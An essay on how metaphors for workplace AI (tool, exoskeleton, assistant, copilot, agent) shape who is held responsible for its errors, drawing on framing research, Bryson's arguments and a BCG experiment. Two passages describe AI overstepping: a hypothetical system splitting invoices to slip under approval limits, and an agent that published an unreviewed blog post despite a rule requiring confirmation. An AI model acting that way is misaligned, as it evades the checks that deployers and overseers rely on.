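# What the metaphors for working with AI imply about who is responsible

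## What a metaphor carries, and what it means to be responsible

People who build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) at work usually describe it by comparison with something older. They call a system a tool, an exoskeleton, an assistant, a copilot, a colleague or an agent. Each name is a framing, a choice of words that presents the system as a familiar kind of thing. These names bear on responsibility because the older things come with settled expectations. People don't blame a hammer for a bent nail, and they expect a captain to be able to overrule a copilot. Anyone who uses one of these names for AI may carry over the expectation, whether or not it fits the software.

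Researchers disagree about how far this borrowing goes. They dispute whether it changes whom people blame for a mistake and how carefully they check the work, whether courts consider it or contracts reflect it, and whether new names appear because the systems have changed. These disputes depend on how a metaphor affects its readers and on what people mean when they call someone responsible.

### How a metaphor works

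The best-known modern account of metaphor is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argued, mainly from everyday English, that metaphor belongs to thinking as much as to talking. People understand one thing (the target), usually something abstract or new, through another that they know better (the source). In "argument is war", one of the book's examples, war is the source and argument is the target, so English speakers talk of attacking or defending a claim.

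A metaphor carries assumptions, as well as a name, from its source to its target. Lakoff and Johnson give the example "time is money". Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so people who think of time as money also treat time as limited and valuable. Someone who complains that a meeting "cost an hour" assumes both without stating either. These unstated assumptions are called entailments. The word "copilot" entails a captain who holds command and can overrule the copilot. A company that sells a copilot can therefore imply that its customers will stay in charge without explicitly promising it.

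Psychologists trace entailments to the way readers fill gaps. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) tell a three-sentence story about a woman called Isabel. She goes to a restaurant, orders a burger but sends it back because it is overcooked, and later leaves in a hurry. Readers assume a menu, a server and a bill, and may wonder whether she left without paying. If Isabel goes to a friend's barbecue instead, readers no longer assume a bill, and her hurry looks more like embarrassment, even though the other two sentences are the same. Readers build a model of the situation from a few words and fill in the rest from memory, and the opening determines which memories they use.

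For centuries people explained the mind by comparing it to machines, from clockwork to the computer. With AI, as *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) points out, they now explain a machine by comparing it to the mind. The mind feels familiar because everyone knows what it is like to think, but nobody understands very well how thinking works. The comparison can therefore leave people feeling that they understand an AI system when they don't.

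Mishra and Henriksen also collected metaphors for generative AI and sorted them by what each one highlights and hides. Their human-like group includes assistant, copilot, collaborator and agent. In their view, these words highlight helpfulness and partnership but hide the system's lack of real intentions and accountability. Mechanical names such as "calculator for words" hide the capacity of these systems to produce surprising output. These interpretations are plausible, but finding out whether a metaphor changes what readers conclude requires an experiment.

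### The beast and the virus

Writers on AI metaphors tend to cite an experiment about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

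The researchers had asked 28 other people what to do about a literal beast or a literal virus loose in a city. People wanted to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it, but for the virus they wanted to find the source and stop the spread. If the metaphors led students to think in the same way, "beast" readers should favour police and prisons, and "virus" readers should favour work on causes such as poverty and poor schools. Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which report each student had seen. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, against 56% of those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the statistics, and only 15, or 3%, picked out the metaphor.

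Further experiments in the same paper narrowed down the cause. Changing one word in the first sentence, from "beast" to "virus", was enough to lower the figure from 71% to 54%. But when people gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report that contained neither, both groups answered alike (64% and 65%), so the word had an effect only when it described crime. In another version, participants chose a topic to investigate, and 40% of beast readers picked the police or the prisons, against 22% of virus readers. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the last sentence, the difference disappeared. They concluded that an early metaphor organises whatever the reader learns next. If the same holds for software, product names come early enough to have an effect, because a buyer usually meets the name before the product. In their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors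 Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the effect appeared even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find this effect. The original study had no neutral version, so they added one that simply called crime a "problem". The rest of the report was also full of phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that fit a beast or a virus equally well and might have strengthened the metaphor's effect. They removed these phrases from half of the texts. In four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, the metaphor made no difference. The largest had 1,026 participants, although only 350 of them read the original beast or virus text. Where Steen and colleagues asked for opinions both before and after the reading, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement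 whichever version they got.

The reply came a year later, and much of it concerned one answer option. Participants in these later studies ranked five policies, including neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, collected new ratings and found that people now saw the programmes as closer to social reform, with a score of 37 on a scale where 100 is pure enforcement, down from 59 a few years before. They pooled the 350 answers with those from a new experiment. Under the new coding, 34.0% of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6% of virus readers. Under the old coding, beast readers were less likely than virus readers to choose it.

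A result that reverses when one option is recoded deserves some suspicion, even when there is a good argument for the new coding. A second new experiment is more persuasive because it left out the disputed option and had people choose between street patrols and school reform. Among 521 people, 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The gap was less than 8 percentage points, down from 18 in the first experiment in 2011. The original paper had also emphasized that the metaphor affected opinion more than political party did. In the 2015 experiment, party mattered nearly three times as much as the metaphor, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols.

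A small German study leaves the question open. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, analysed answers from 115 people and reported a successful replication, which seems generous. They found the effect using a test for a difference in one direction only, after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When those answers were included, as in the original procedure, the difference was no longer significant.

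The broadest evidence comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which combined 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants in total. On average, a metaphorical message moved people 0.11 standard deviations further than a literal one, a small effect by the usual convention (around 0.2 or below). Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04. The effect was 0.22 for messages that followed the logic of a metaphor throughout, such as election coverage that dwells on who is winning, whether or not it uses the vocabulary of a race. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29), including beliefs about who is to blame, than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no clear effect on what people intended to do. The analysis leaves out the 2011 experiment, which had no literal version to compare with.

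So a metaphor can shift a judgement, but probably not by much, and a name alone probably has less effect than a whole presentation built around it. It would be rash to conclude from the Addison experiments that calling software a colleague transforms how people treat it. Business advice sometimes draws that conclusion anyway. In *Why thinking of AI as a “partner” can be counterproductive*, the consultants Maitret and Avery (2024) cite the 2011 result as showing that leaders must choose the right metaphor for AI, and they recommend "assistant" over "partner". They don't mention the later problems with that result. Experiments that vary the name of an AI system are better evidence of how the name affects people's treatment of it.

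### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail while the driver is at the wheel, and the van rolls into a shop window. A mechanic skipped the last brake inspection, a depot manager runs the fleet, and a delivery firm employs all three. Who is responsible for the damage?

The driver, the mechanic, the depot manager and the firm are all responsible, each in a different sense. The driver has causal responsibility because she brought the damage about, which implies nothing about fault. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and is at fault, and here it belongs to the mechanic. The depot manager has accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences within an organisation. He has to tell head office how a van went out without an inspection, even if he never touched the van. The firm has liability, the legal duty to pay or be penalised for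 harm, because in most legal systems employers pay for their employees' negligence at work.

People arguing about AI often switch between these senses of "responsible". A manager who says the system made the mistake may mean only that the error started there, while her listeners hear an excuse. A contract that makes the customer bear every loss settles who pays, but not whether the customer did anything wrong.

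Blame is the most demanding of the four. Most people think it unfair to blame someone who had no control over what happened and no way of knowing that it might. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn make both control and knowledge harder to establish. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer can answer for the design and the operator for the use, because each can foresee more or less what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither of them could have predicted or prevented. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed for a harm.

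Such a gap is primarily a gap in blame. A legislature can still decide who pays, and a firm can still name a manager who has to explain, without finding anyone at fault. People may also still blame someone despite the gap, often the person nearest the machine, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

### Six names and one invoice

Four of the six names need little introduction. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears in order to lift or carry more. An agent, in the older sense of the word, is someone who acts on behalf of another person or firm, the principal, within limits that the principal sets. In ordinary use, before anyone applies them to software, the six words divide up the work and the fault roughly like this:

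| Framing | Who acts | Who should check | Whom people presume at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | The user | The user, or the maker of a defective tool |
| Exoskeleton | The wearer, with added strength | The wearer | The wearer, or the maker if the frame fails |
| Assistant | The assistant prepares, the boss decides | The boss, before accepting the work | The boss who accepted it |
| Copilot | Both, under the captain's command | The captain, throughout | The captain |
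| Colleague | Each does a share | Each checks the other | Whoever did the faulty share, or the team |
| Agent | The agent, within its authority | The principal, through limits and review | The principal, or an agent who exceeded the authority |

Further down the table, someone or something other than the person in charge does more of the work. The blame shifts less than the work does, because bosses, captains and principals all answer for work they did not do themselves. Assistants, copilots, colleagues and agents are also normally people, whom an employer can dismiss and a court can fine.

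In the following invented case, the facts stay the same while the metaphor for the AI changes. A firm uses an AI system that matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and recommends which ones to pay. One day the system recommends paying a $40,000 invoice that the firm has already paid. A clerk approves it with one click, one of 300 approvals that day, and the firm pays it again. A developer built the system, the firm bought it, and a finance manager configured it.

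AI policy usually calls the company that builds a system the developer, the organisation that puts it to work the deployer (here the firm), and the person who works with it the user (here the clerk). Oversight covers the checks and approvals people use to supervise the system, and their power to stop or correct it. The clerk's click is a form of oversight, though perhaps a weak one, since 300 approvals in an eight-hour day leave an average of 96 seconds for each, even if the clerk does nothing else.

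It is fairly clear that the second payment would not have gone out if either the recommendation or the click had been missing. It is much less clear who did wrong, who owes the directors an explanation, and who bears the loss if the supplier does not return the money. Someone who thinks of the system as a tool will probably look first at the clerk who used it and the manager who set it up, while someone who thinks of it as an agent is more likely to ask what authority the firm had given it and who was supposed to review the results.

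## AI as a tool or an exoskeleton: the people behind it answer

People who insist on calling AI a tool do so because they think responsibility has to end with someone who can bear it, and software can't. They know that AI can write a letter or plan a journey and a hammer can't. The exoskeleton is a variant, popular with consultants and software vendors, in which the tool and its user act as one. Both metaphors keep responsibility with people, but calling AI a tool leaves open which people, while calling it an exoskeleton tends to make only the wearer responsible.

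### Why software can't take the blame

Since 1998, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson has written about the confusion that human-like descriptions of AI cause. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (Bryson, 2018), she argues that law compensates some victims but mostly keeps order by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear in advance. This works on people because they dread isolation, lost status and years in jail, and on companies as long as the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong. Bryson mentions a woman who won an enormous settlement after McDonald's coffee burned her. In Bryson's reading, the sum had little to do with what the woman needed, but a smaller one would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler.

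A court can't deter software with punishment as it can a person. Bryson imagines fitting a robot with a timer and a bomb that explodes if the robot is alone for five minutes. The explosion would harm the robot far more than ten minutes of loneliness harms a person, but it would not give the robot a motive to seek company. If someone added the same module to a smartphone, she asks, "what other component of that phone would know or care?" She concludes that when an AI system breaks the law, the person who chose to let it run autonomously must pay the fine or go to jail.

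Bryson doubts that it would be easy to build a machine that did mind, and she argues that nobody should try. People would be buying and selling something that can suffer. It would also help companies escape their obligations. A firm could automate part of its business, register the software as a legal person and limit its own losses to the cost of the registration, much as people already use shell companies. This part of her argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, so it is less likely to become outdated than a list of things machines can't do.

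In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, who studies digital work at Copenhagen Business School and the Oxford Internet Institute, compares three framings of AI: competitor, collaborator and tool. She prefers the tool because it puts a person "at the helm", using AI for their own ends. Her argument relies largely on a list of abilities that she says an agent must have and machines currently lack, namely forethought, intention, self-regulation and self-reflection. She adds that describing AI as a rival with its own agency really hands that agency to the people who design and control the machines.

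The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr makes a similar point about vocabulary. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, he writes that words such as "hallucinating", "companion" and "assistant" give human qualities to artefacts, whereas people don't traditionally call industrial machines "strong", although these machines lift far more than people can. He thinks that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators dodge responsibility. AIhub's *The Accountability Vacuum* (2026) similarly argues that when someone describes a system's ability to work for long stretches without instructions as moral agency, the label helps to deflect responsibility from people. These are predictions about how audiences react to words, and Bryson's argument about punishment doesn't depend on them.

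Bryson has since turned to how organisations lose track of who is responsible. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost when an office starts using AI. They argue that these sinks result from human decisions, such as buying a system that keeps no usable records or putting it where no official answers for its output, and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. Officials who believe that AI is unaccountable by nature may cause the problem themselves, because they won't think to ask a supplier for records. Schmitz and Bryson want public bodies to keep clear lines of human accountability and to make sure that people who work with AI can verify that it functions correctly. They would also keep AI out of places where it weakens the body's legitimacy or its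 long-term care for public institutions.

### The user's error and the maker's defect

If responsibility belongs to the people behind the tool, there are at least two candidates. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on a paper about the moral status of robots, says responsibility might lie with the person who used the tool, but also lies with the person who made it. His answer combines two different ideas of what a tool is.

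A chisel is a tool in the first sense. A carpenter knows from practice how it cuts hard and soft wood, and she controls every stroke, so if she ruins a joint, she blames herself. An electric kettle is a tool in the second sense. Its owner can't inspect the wiring and needs no skill to boil water, so if the kettle gives him a shock, he blames the manufacturer. Product liability law builds on the second sense.

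The two kinds of tool need different oversight. A chisel needs a trained user who inspects their own work, while a kettle needs a maker who tests the design before selling it, warns buyers about known dangers, collects fault reports and recalls bad batches. Neither approach can replace the other, since training kettle owners would do little about faulty wiring and a recall wouldn't help a careless carpenter. An organisation that calls its AI a tool may therefore spend money on the wrong safeguard if its managers have the wrong kind of tool in mind.

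An AI system resembles both a carpenter's tool and a kettle. The user writes the request and sees the result, as a carpenter does, but can't look inside the system, just as a kettle's owner can't look inside the kettle's workings. The maker of a general-purpose system can't test every use customers will find for it. Each therefore has an excuse. The developer can say it warned users to check the output, and the user can say the product would save no time if anyone checked it properly.

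The comparison with a carpenter fits less easily when software proposes its own solutions. Douglas, Howard and Lacey (2021), in *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products*, discuss programs that generate designs for physical products, for example by evolving them over many rounds of selection. Engineers who use such a program may stop believing that they are wholly responsible for flaws in the product. Douglas and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility from capacity responsibility, which belongs only to those with the abilities needed to be held responsible. A program can cause a flaw without having those abilities, so the engineers can't pass the blame to it. The distinction doesn't settle how the engineers and the program's developer should divide the blame.

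Records can help with that division. Bryson would require developers to document how they built and trained a system, and to have it log its decisions and the information behind them, much as a company keeps financial accounts. A log might show that the user dismissed a warning, or that the system never produced one. It might also show that neither the user nor the developer made the important choice. Under Bryson's rule about letting a system run autonomously, the responsible party is often the deployer, who is closer to the owner of the workshop than to the carpenter or the manufacturer, because the owner decides who uses which machine, how fast, and with what checks.

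### The person inside the machine

The exoskeleton metaphor puts the user back at the centre, an idea much older than generative AI. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes earlier machines in which the human operator supplied the initiative and the direction, while the mechanical parts extended first the arm and then the eye. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the name "mechanically extended man" for this arrangement, and an exoskeleton fits it exactly.

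Licklider himself wanted a closer partnership. In 1957 he recorded his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and otherwise getting into a position to think. Computers could take over that work while people set the goals and judged the results. (Margaryan quotes him as giving the goal-setting to "mechanically-extended man", but in his paper that phrase names the older arrangement.) He also expected the human and computer contributions to many operations to blend so completely that nobody could separate them neatly afterwards. His example was a computer that suggests a course of action matching the operator's own intuition. If the action turns out badly, it is hard to say whose idea it was.

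Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, thought of a person and a computer as a single system. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he argued that a person's ability to write an important memo, for example, belongs to the whole made up of the person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them. When a computer joins the tools, the whole system "possesses the amplified intelligence", not the person or the machine alone. But Engelbart was more optimistic than Licklider about separating the joint work, because he believed every joint process can ultimately be divided into steps carried out by the human and steps carried out by the tool. If he was right, an investigator can find the faulty step, even though the ability belongs to the whole.

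The current debate owes more to *Stop Thinking of AI as a Coworker. It's an Exoskeleton*, an essay that the software company Kasava published in February 2026. It opens with real exoskeletons. Ford workers who lift their arms overhead 4,600 times a day wear a vest that takes 5 to 15 pounds of the load off each arm, and injuries in the units that use it reportedly fell by 83%. The worker still does the lifting, and the author wants AI to work the same way. The author thinks companies that expect an autonomous employee are usually disappointed, because the software lacks context that their staff take for granted. In Kasava's product, the AI reads every change to a company's code and points out risks, and people decide what to do about them.

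The author uses the metaphor to advise companies to break jobs into small tasks and build a separate, narrow AI component for each one. The advice is also to keep a person in charge of decisions and make the "seams" visible, so that when something fails the company knows which component to repair. This is sensible engineering, and it has much in common with Engelbart's separate steps. But the figures about vests and injuries don't show that AI built this way reduces errors, and the author has a product of this kind to sell.

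The metaphor offers an appealingly simple account of responsibility. If AI only amplifies what a person decides to do, the decision and any blame for it belong entirely to that person and aren't shared with the machine. But the metaphor also tends to leave out the maker. Manufacturers of real exoskeletons are responsible for a joint that locks. In the essay, the customer debugs a failing component, and the author doesn't discuss what a vendor owes when the vendor made that component.

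The consultancy BCG, which helped to popularise the metaphor, comes closer to treating the worker and the AI as one. Its research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, proposes that businesses use the "augmented" worker, a person combined with generative AI, as their unit of analysis. On this view, skills no longer belong to the individual alone. That may help a firm decide whom to hire or what work to take on, but it is less help in deciding whom to blame, because the firm can reprimand or dismiss only the person.

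### What happened when consultants took it off

BCG's proposal came from an experiment with its own staff. Several of the researchers presented the experiment to business readers in *GenAI as an ‘exoskeleton’* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2024). The research paper is *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, 2024). Most of its authors worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Emma Wiles of Boston University was a paid consultant to BCG at the time.

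In March and April 2024 the researchers tested whether consultants without technical jobs could do data science with ChatGPT's help. They randomly divided 986 volunteers into two groups, and 487 of them finished the tasks. One group received 15 to 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The control group received similar training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Everyone then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three. The three tasks were writing code to clean and combine data, judging statistical advice and the output of models, and predicting international football results as a basis for investment.

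BCG and OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT was useful as a guide but gave wrong answers if participants left the work to it. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The ChatGPT group beat the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. In coding, the control group scored 63 points below the data scientists, while the ChatGPT group scored 14 below, a difference that could be due to chance. In prediction, the ChatGPT group remained far below the data scientists.

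Afterwards the participants answered five questions about probability, machine learning and coding without AI. The ChatGPT group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, since the extra ability disappears when the wearer takes it off. (The paper's online appendix even has "Temporary Exoskeleton" in its title.)

The consultants who used ChatGPT learned no more than colleagues who had spent the session with search engines, though five questions at the end of one session could easily miss a small gain. They did not lose anything they had known before, so the experiment is not evidence that AI erodes skills, although people sometimes cite it that way. Evidence of loss comes from other research. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of handing mental work to AI and found the worry about losing particular skills well grounded.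 They are less sure that AI wears down basic mental abilities, which seem to resist change in either direction, since practice at a mental task mostly improves performance on that task.

Another result matters more for responsibility. Before and after the tasks, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems, such as choosing the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. After a few hours of using ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group gave less accurate estimates than the control group. On the four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

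A carpenter can be blamed for bad work because she normally learns a chisel's limits by using it. These consultants misjudged the limits of a system that helped them produce work they could not have produced alone. The BCG Henderson Institute concedes that such workers may lack the knowledge to check their output, and so may not notice when the AI is wrong. In practice they need a second person, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to evaluate the work of less technical colleagues. This is good advice, but it makes the exoskeleton metaphor much less simple, because the wearer now shares responsibility with someone else.

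In *He's more machine now than man* (2026), the blogger polymathmind proposes an easier check, which is to take the AI away briefly and ask workers to explain and defend what they produced. This would catch people who don't understand their own reports, but would miss an error that the worker believes and the AI doesn't flag.

The experiment is also more than two years old, and it deliberately used tasks that GPT-4 could not do alone. Current systems can do much more data science without help. The more work they do alone, the less their user resembles someone wearing an exoskeleton and supplying every movement.

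### Harari's objection

"AI is not a tool, it is an agent," the historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that Margaryan quotes. He argued that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The carpenter is to blame for a bad joint because her chisel made no choices, so if Harari is right, that reasoning doesn't apply to someone using AI.

Suppose a manager tells an AI system to reduce the firm's late-payment fees, and the system splits large invoices into sums small enough to need no approval. The fees go down, but nobody asked for the splitting, and perhaps nobody at the developer or the firm had thought of it. Since the system chose this method to meet the manager's goal, it seems odd to say that she split the invoices in the sense that a carpenter cuts wood.

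Margaryan replies that the system lacks intention and self-reflection, so what it did was not a decision in the full sense. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) similarly argues that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This reply has become less convincing now that people give general-purpose systems a new objective with every request and leave the steps to them. Even if the systems don't "really" intend anything, what they will do is no easier to foresee, and whether it is fair to blame someone depends largely on whether they could have foreseen the outcome.

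Bryson has a better reply, which is to accept Harari's use of the word "agent". In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026), a keynote to researchers who build software agents, she defines an agent as anything that brings about change, including a chemical agent. She defines responsibility separately, as a property that members of a society assign to one another to keep that society going, which implies that they are peers. A system could therefore make brilliant decisions and still not be a candidate for blame. Even animals with rich social lives don't qualify. Parrots care about status and take part in human households, she observes, but they will never take part in human law.

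Some philosophers think machines could qualify as responsible agents. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that the main capacities a moral agent needs, such as acting and responding to moral reasons, don't require consciousness. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, thinks that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. He is answering the objection that such agents, like manipulated people, don't really control what they do. By contrast, Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that even a machine that chooses its actions has an excuse, because its designers set the basis on which it chooses.

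The most practical challenge is that people blame and fine companies every day, though companies are not human either. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concludes that under certain conditions AI systems could be responsible in the way that companies are. Bryson answers that fining a company works only because the people who control it feel the loss, and that fines fail when they don't, as with shell companies. I see no people inside a piece of software who could feel such a loss.

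The two views are closer than they look on what to do in the meantime. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers engineer them to function as moral agents or if there is "some liability-transfer arrangement in place". Until someone builds a system that functions as a moral agent, only the second option is available, and it makes a person or a firm liable.

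So Harari's objection counts against the tool view as a description of the software, but not as an account of who should answer for what it does. Schmitz and Bryson largely accept this. They note that ordinary tools serve a particular purpose, while suppliers now sell general-purpose AI systems and increasingly present them as agents. They would rather compare AI to the rules and procedures of an office, which shape what officials do but are neither tools nor officials.

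The tool view is weaker on blame. Under Bryson's rule, the firm must answer for the split invoices because it let the system act on payments, but this doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. A defender of the tool view can argue that it was wrong to give payment powers to a system nobody had properly tested. Bryson's keynote abstract describes experienced builders of such systems watching in horror as "ordinary users blithely give password and credit card control" to unvalidated software. This argument is convincing when the danger was familiar. If a careful firm tested the system and it still did something nobody could have expected, the responsibility gap that Matthias described remains, and Bryson's rule settles only who must pay and explain what happened.

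The exoskeleton metaphor fits less well when AI systems choose their own means. *Neither Coworker Nor Exoskeleton*, a reply to Kasava's essay, appeared on a blog that an AI agent writes. According to the post, a scheduled job started the agent at about five in the morning, while its owner slept. The agent read the essay on a news site and published a response that nobody had requested or reviewed. An exoskeleton needs a wearer, but nobody was operating the agent at the time. The post also points out that the agent had shown a persistent bias towards one kind of behaviour, which its owner had to correct, and that this is a different kind of fault from a worn-out motor.

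Kasava's essay describes even such agents as extensions of human decisions and context. That is true in a limited sense, because the owner installed the software, scheduled the job and gave it permission to publish. On Bryson's rule, he is therefore responsible for the post. But he is responsible as the deployer of a machine he left running, not as the wearer of an exoskeleton. Instead of constant supervision, the post recommends letting the agent take some actions alone, requiring confirmation for others, and forbidding some entirely. It lists publishing to outside platforms among the actions that need confirmation, so publishing the post broke that rule unless the agent's own blog doesn't count as an outside platform.

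### Who answers for the second payment

In the craftsman's version of the tool view, responsibility in the invoice case falls first on the clerk, who approved a $40,000 payment that the firm had already made. But the clerk had 300 approvals to get through and couldn't set the pace of the work as a carpenter can. If the finance manager set up the work so that nobody could do it carefully, much of the fault is his. The remedy is to train the clerk and allow enough time to compare each invoice with past payments.

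If the system is a manufactured product, the first question is whether it should have caught the duplicate. A buyer could reasonably expect that from software made solely to match invoices to orders. The developer is therefore at fault, unless the manager switched the check off or connected the system to incomplete payment records. A good log would show whether the manager had done either. The developer should have tested for duplicates before selling the system, and now has to correct it for every customer. Under Bryson's rule, the firm must answer to its directors and suppliers either way, because it chose to let a single click turn a recommendation into a payment.

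Someone who thinks of the AI system as an exoskeleton sees a clerk who can process 300 invoices a day with its help and who paid one of them twice. On this view, the clerk is at fault because the clerk made the decision. People consider the developer's role only if they ask whether the system failed, and the manager's only if they ask who set the workload. Kasava's advice to keep a person in charge of decisions would not have prevented the second payment, because a person was already in charge.

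## AI as an assistant or copilot: the human stays in command

People who call AI an assistant or a copilot usually picture the software doing much of the work by itself and a human accepting, changing or rejecting the result. A boss has a similar arrangement with an assistant who drafts her letters. The assistant may have chosen every word, but the boss could have changed any of them before signing, and whoever receives the letter will hold her to it.

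The copilot metaphor describes current AI better than the exoskeleton metaphor does, because it allows for work that the user didn't do and might not have been able to do. It also gives the user the final say, which is a simple reason to hold the user responsible. That reason is only as strong as the user's opportunity to exercise that final say, and most of the arguments about the metaphor are about how much opportunity the user has.

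### The intern

For people new to AI, the assistant was often an intern. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, popularised the comparison in 2023 with *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Readers had just acquired free interns, he wrote, who "work infinitely fast and sometimes lie to make you happy". Mollick sorted tasks by how closely people should supervise them. They would keep some tasks for themselves and pass others back and forth with the AI. They would delegate tedious, unimportant tasks but still review the results. Tasks that nobody checked at all would be few, at least for the time being. (He admitted that he often had AI write programs in Python, a language he didn't know, and simply used whatever it gave him. That is like signing letters in a language one can't read.)

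By late 2024, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2024) thought the intern metaphor was out of date. He argued that it had suited the error-prone models of early 2023, but that people who still thought of AI as an intern would never ask it to do what a coworker, teacher or coach can do. He would let AI classify millions of social media posts alone, since a few hundred mistakes would not affect the totals, but he would not let it work alone where every detail had to be right. Mollick himself dropped the intern metaphor that November. In *Getting started with AI*, he wrote that any recent leading model was "likely much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder", and he proposed thinking of AI as an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations.

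People check an intern's work because the intern is inexperienced. That reason weakens as the software improves, so the intern metaphor dated quickly. An assistant or copilot can have decades of experience, and the boss or captain still decides because of her position. These two metaphors can therefore still fit as the software improves.

But giving the human the final decision can make the result worse. In a later post, Mollick discusses a study in which doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed patients no better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than ChatGPT alone. One explanation he gives is that the doctors overruled the AI when it was right.

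### From pair programmer to Copilot

The word "copilot" entered AI products through programming. On 29 June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, released a preview of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as programmers typed. GitHub (2021) introduced it as an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers sharing a screen, one writing while the other reviews. The preview's website, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, developed the flying metaphor with the heading "You're the pilot" and testimonials from programmers labelled "Flight reports".

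GitHub's website told programmers to test and review all the code Copilot suggested, and to use it at their own risk. Copilot didn't run the code it suggested. In GitHub's own test, it filled in a missing piece of Python code correctly 43% of the time on the first attempt, and 57% of the time when it had ten attempts.

Microsoft brought the Copilot name to Word, Excel and its other office software on 16 March 2023. Microsoft (2023) told customers "You decide what to keep, modify or discard", and said that Copilot would sometimes be right and at other times "usefully wrong". The company contrasted the copilot with an autopilot, its term for the AI that had ranked news feeds and corrected spelling in the background for years. A commentary in Fortune (2023) used this contrast to reassure worried employees that with a copilot "people are always in control". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya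 Nadella, told CNBC in an interview that humans would now be in the loop. Synthedia's *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot* quotes the interview with some scepticism. Nadella said "We are the Copilot company" in November 2023, according to *Nadella Ignite Keynote Lays Out Copilot AI Vision with Partner Support* (Mackie, 2023).

Microsoft once used "autopilot" for AI that people didn't control, but in September 2026 it announced that Copilot would include a feature called Autopilot. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an always-on agent that customers pay for by usage. Autopilot began to reach some customers on 17 November, according to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026). Spataro also invites people to hand over whole workflows to another feature, Cowork.

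### Lessons from aviation

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), by the Microsoft researchers Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, makes the fullest case for the metaphor. They think it leads people to expect a partner that works under human direction, converses easily, has some initiative and complementary skills, and backs the pilot up by watching the situation and taking over tasks when necessary. They care most that the copilot is subordinate to the pilot, who makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the copilot's duties, and has ultimate responsibility for flying the aircraft.

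Sellen and Horvitz argue that a clear hierarchy makes it explicit who is accountable, and gives that person a reason to look for the best information and think about the consequences. They don't claim that human command always produces better results, and they accept that machines can be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis. They also know Elish's work on people who take the blame for badly designed systems, so they look to aviation for ways to keep the pilot actually in command. Much of what they find goes back to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

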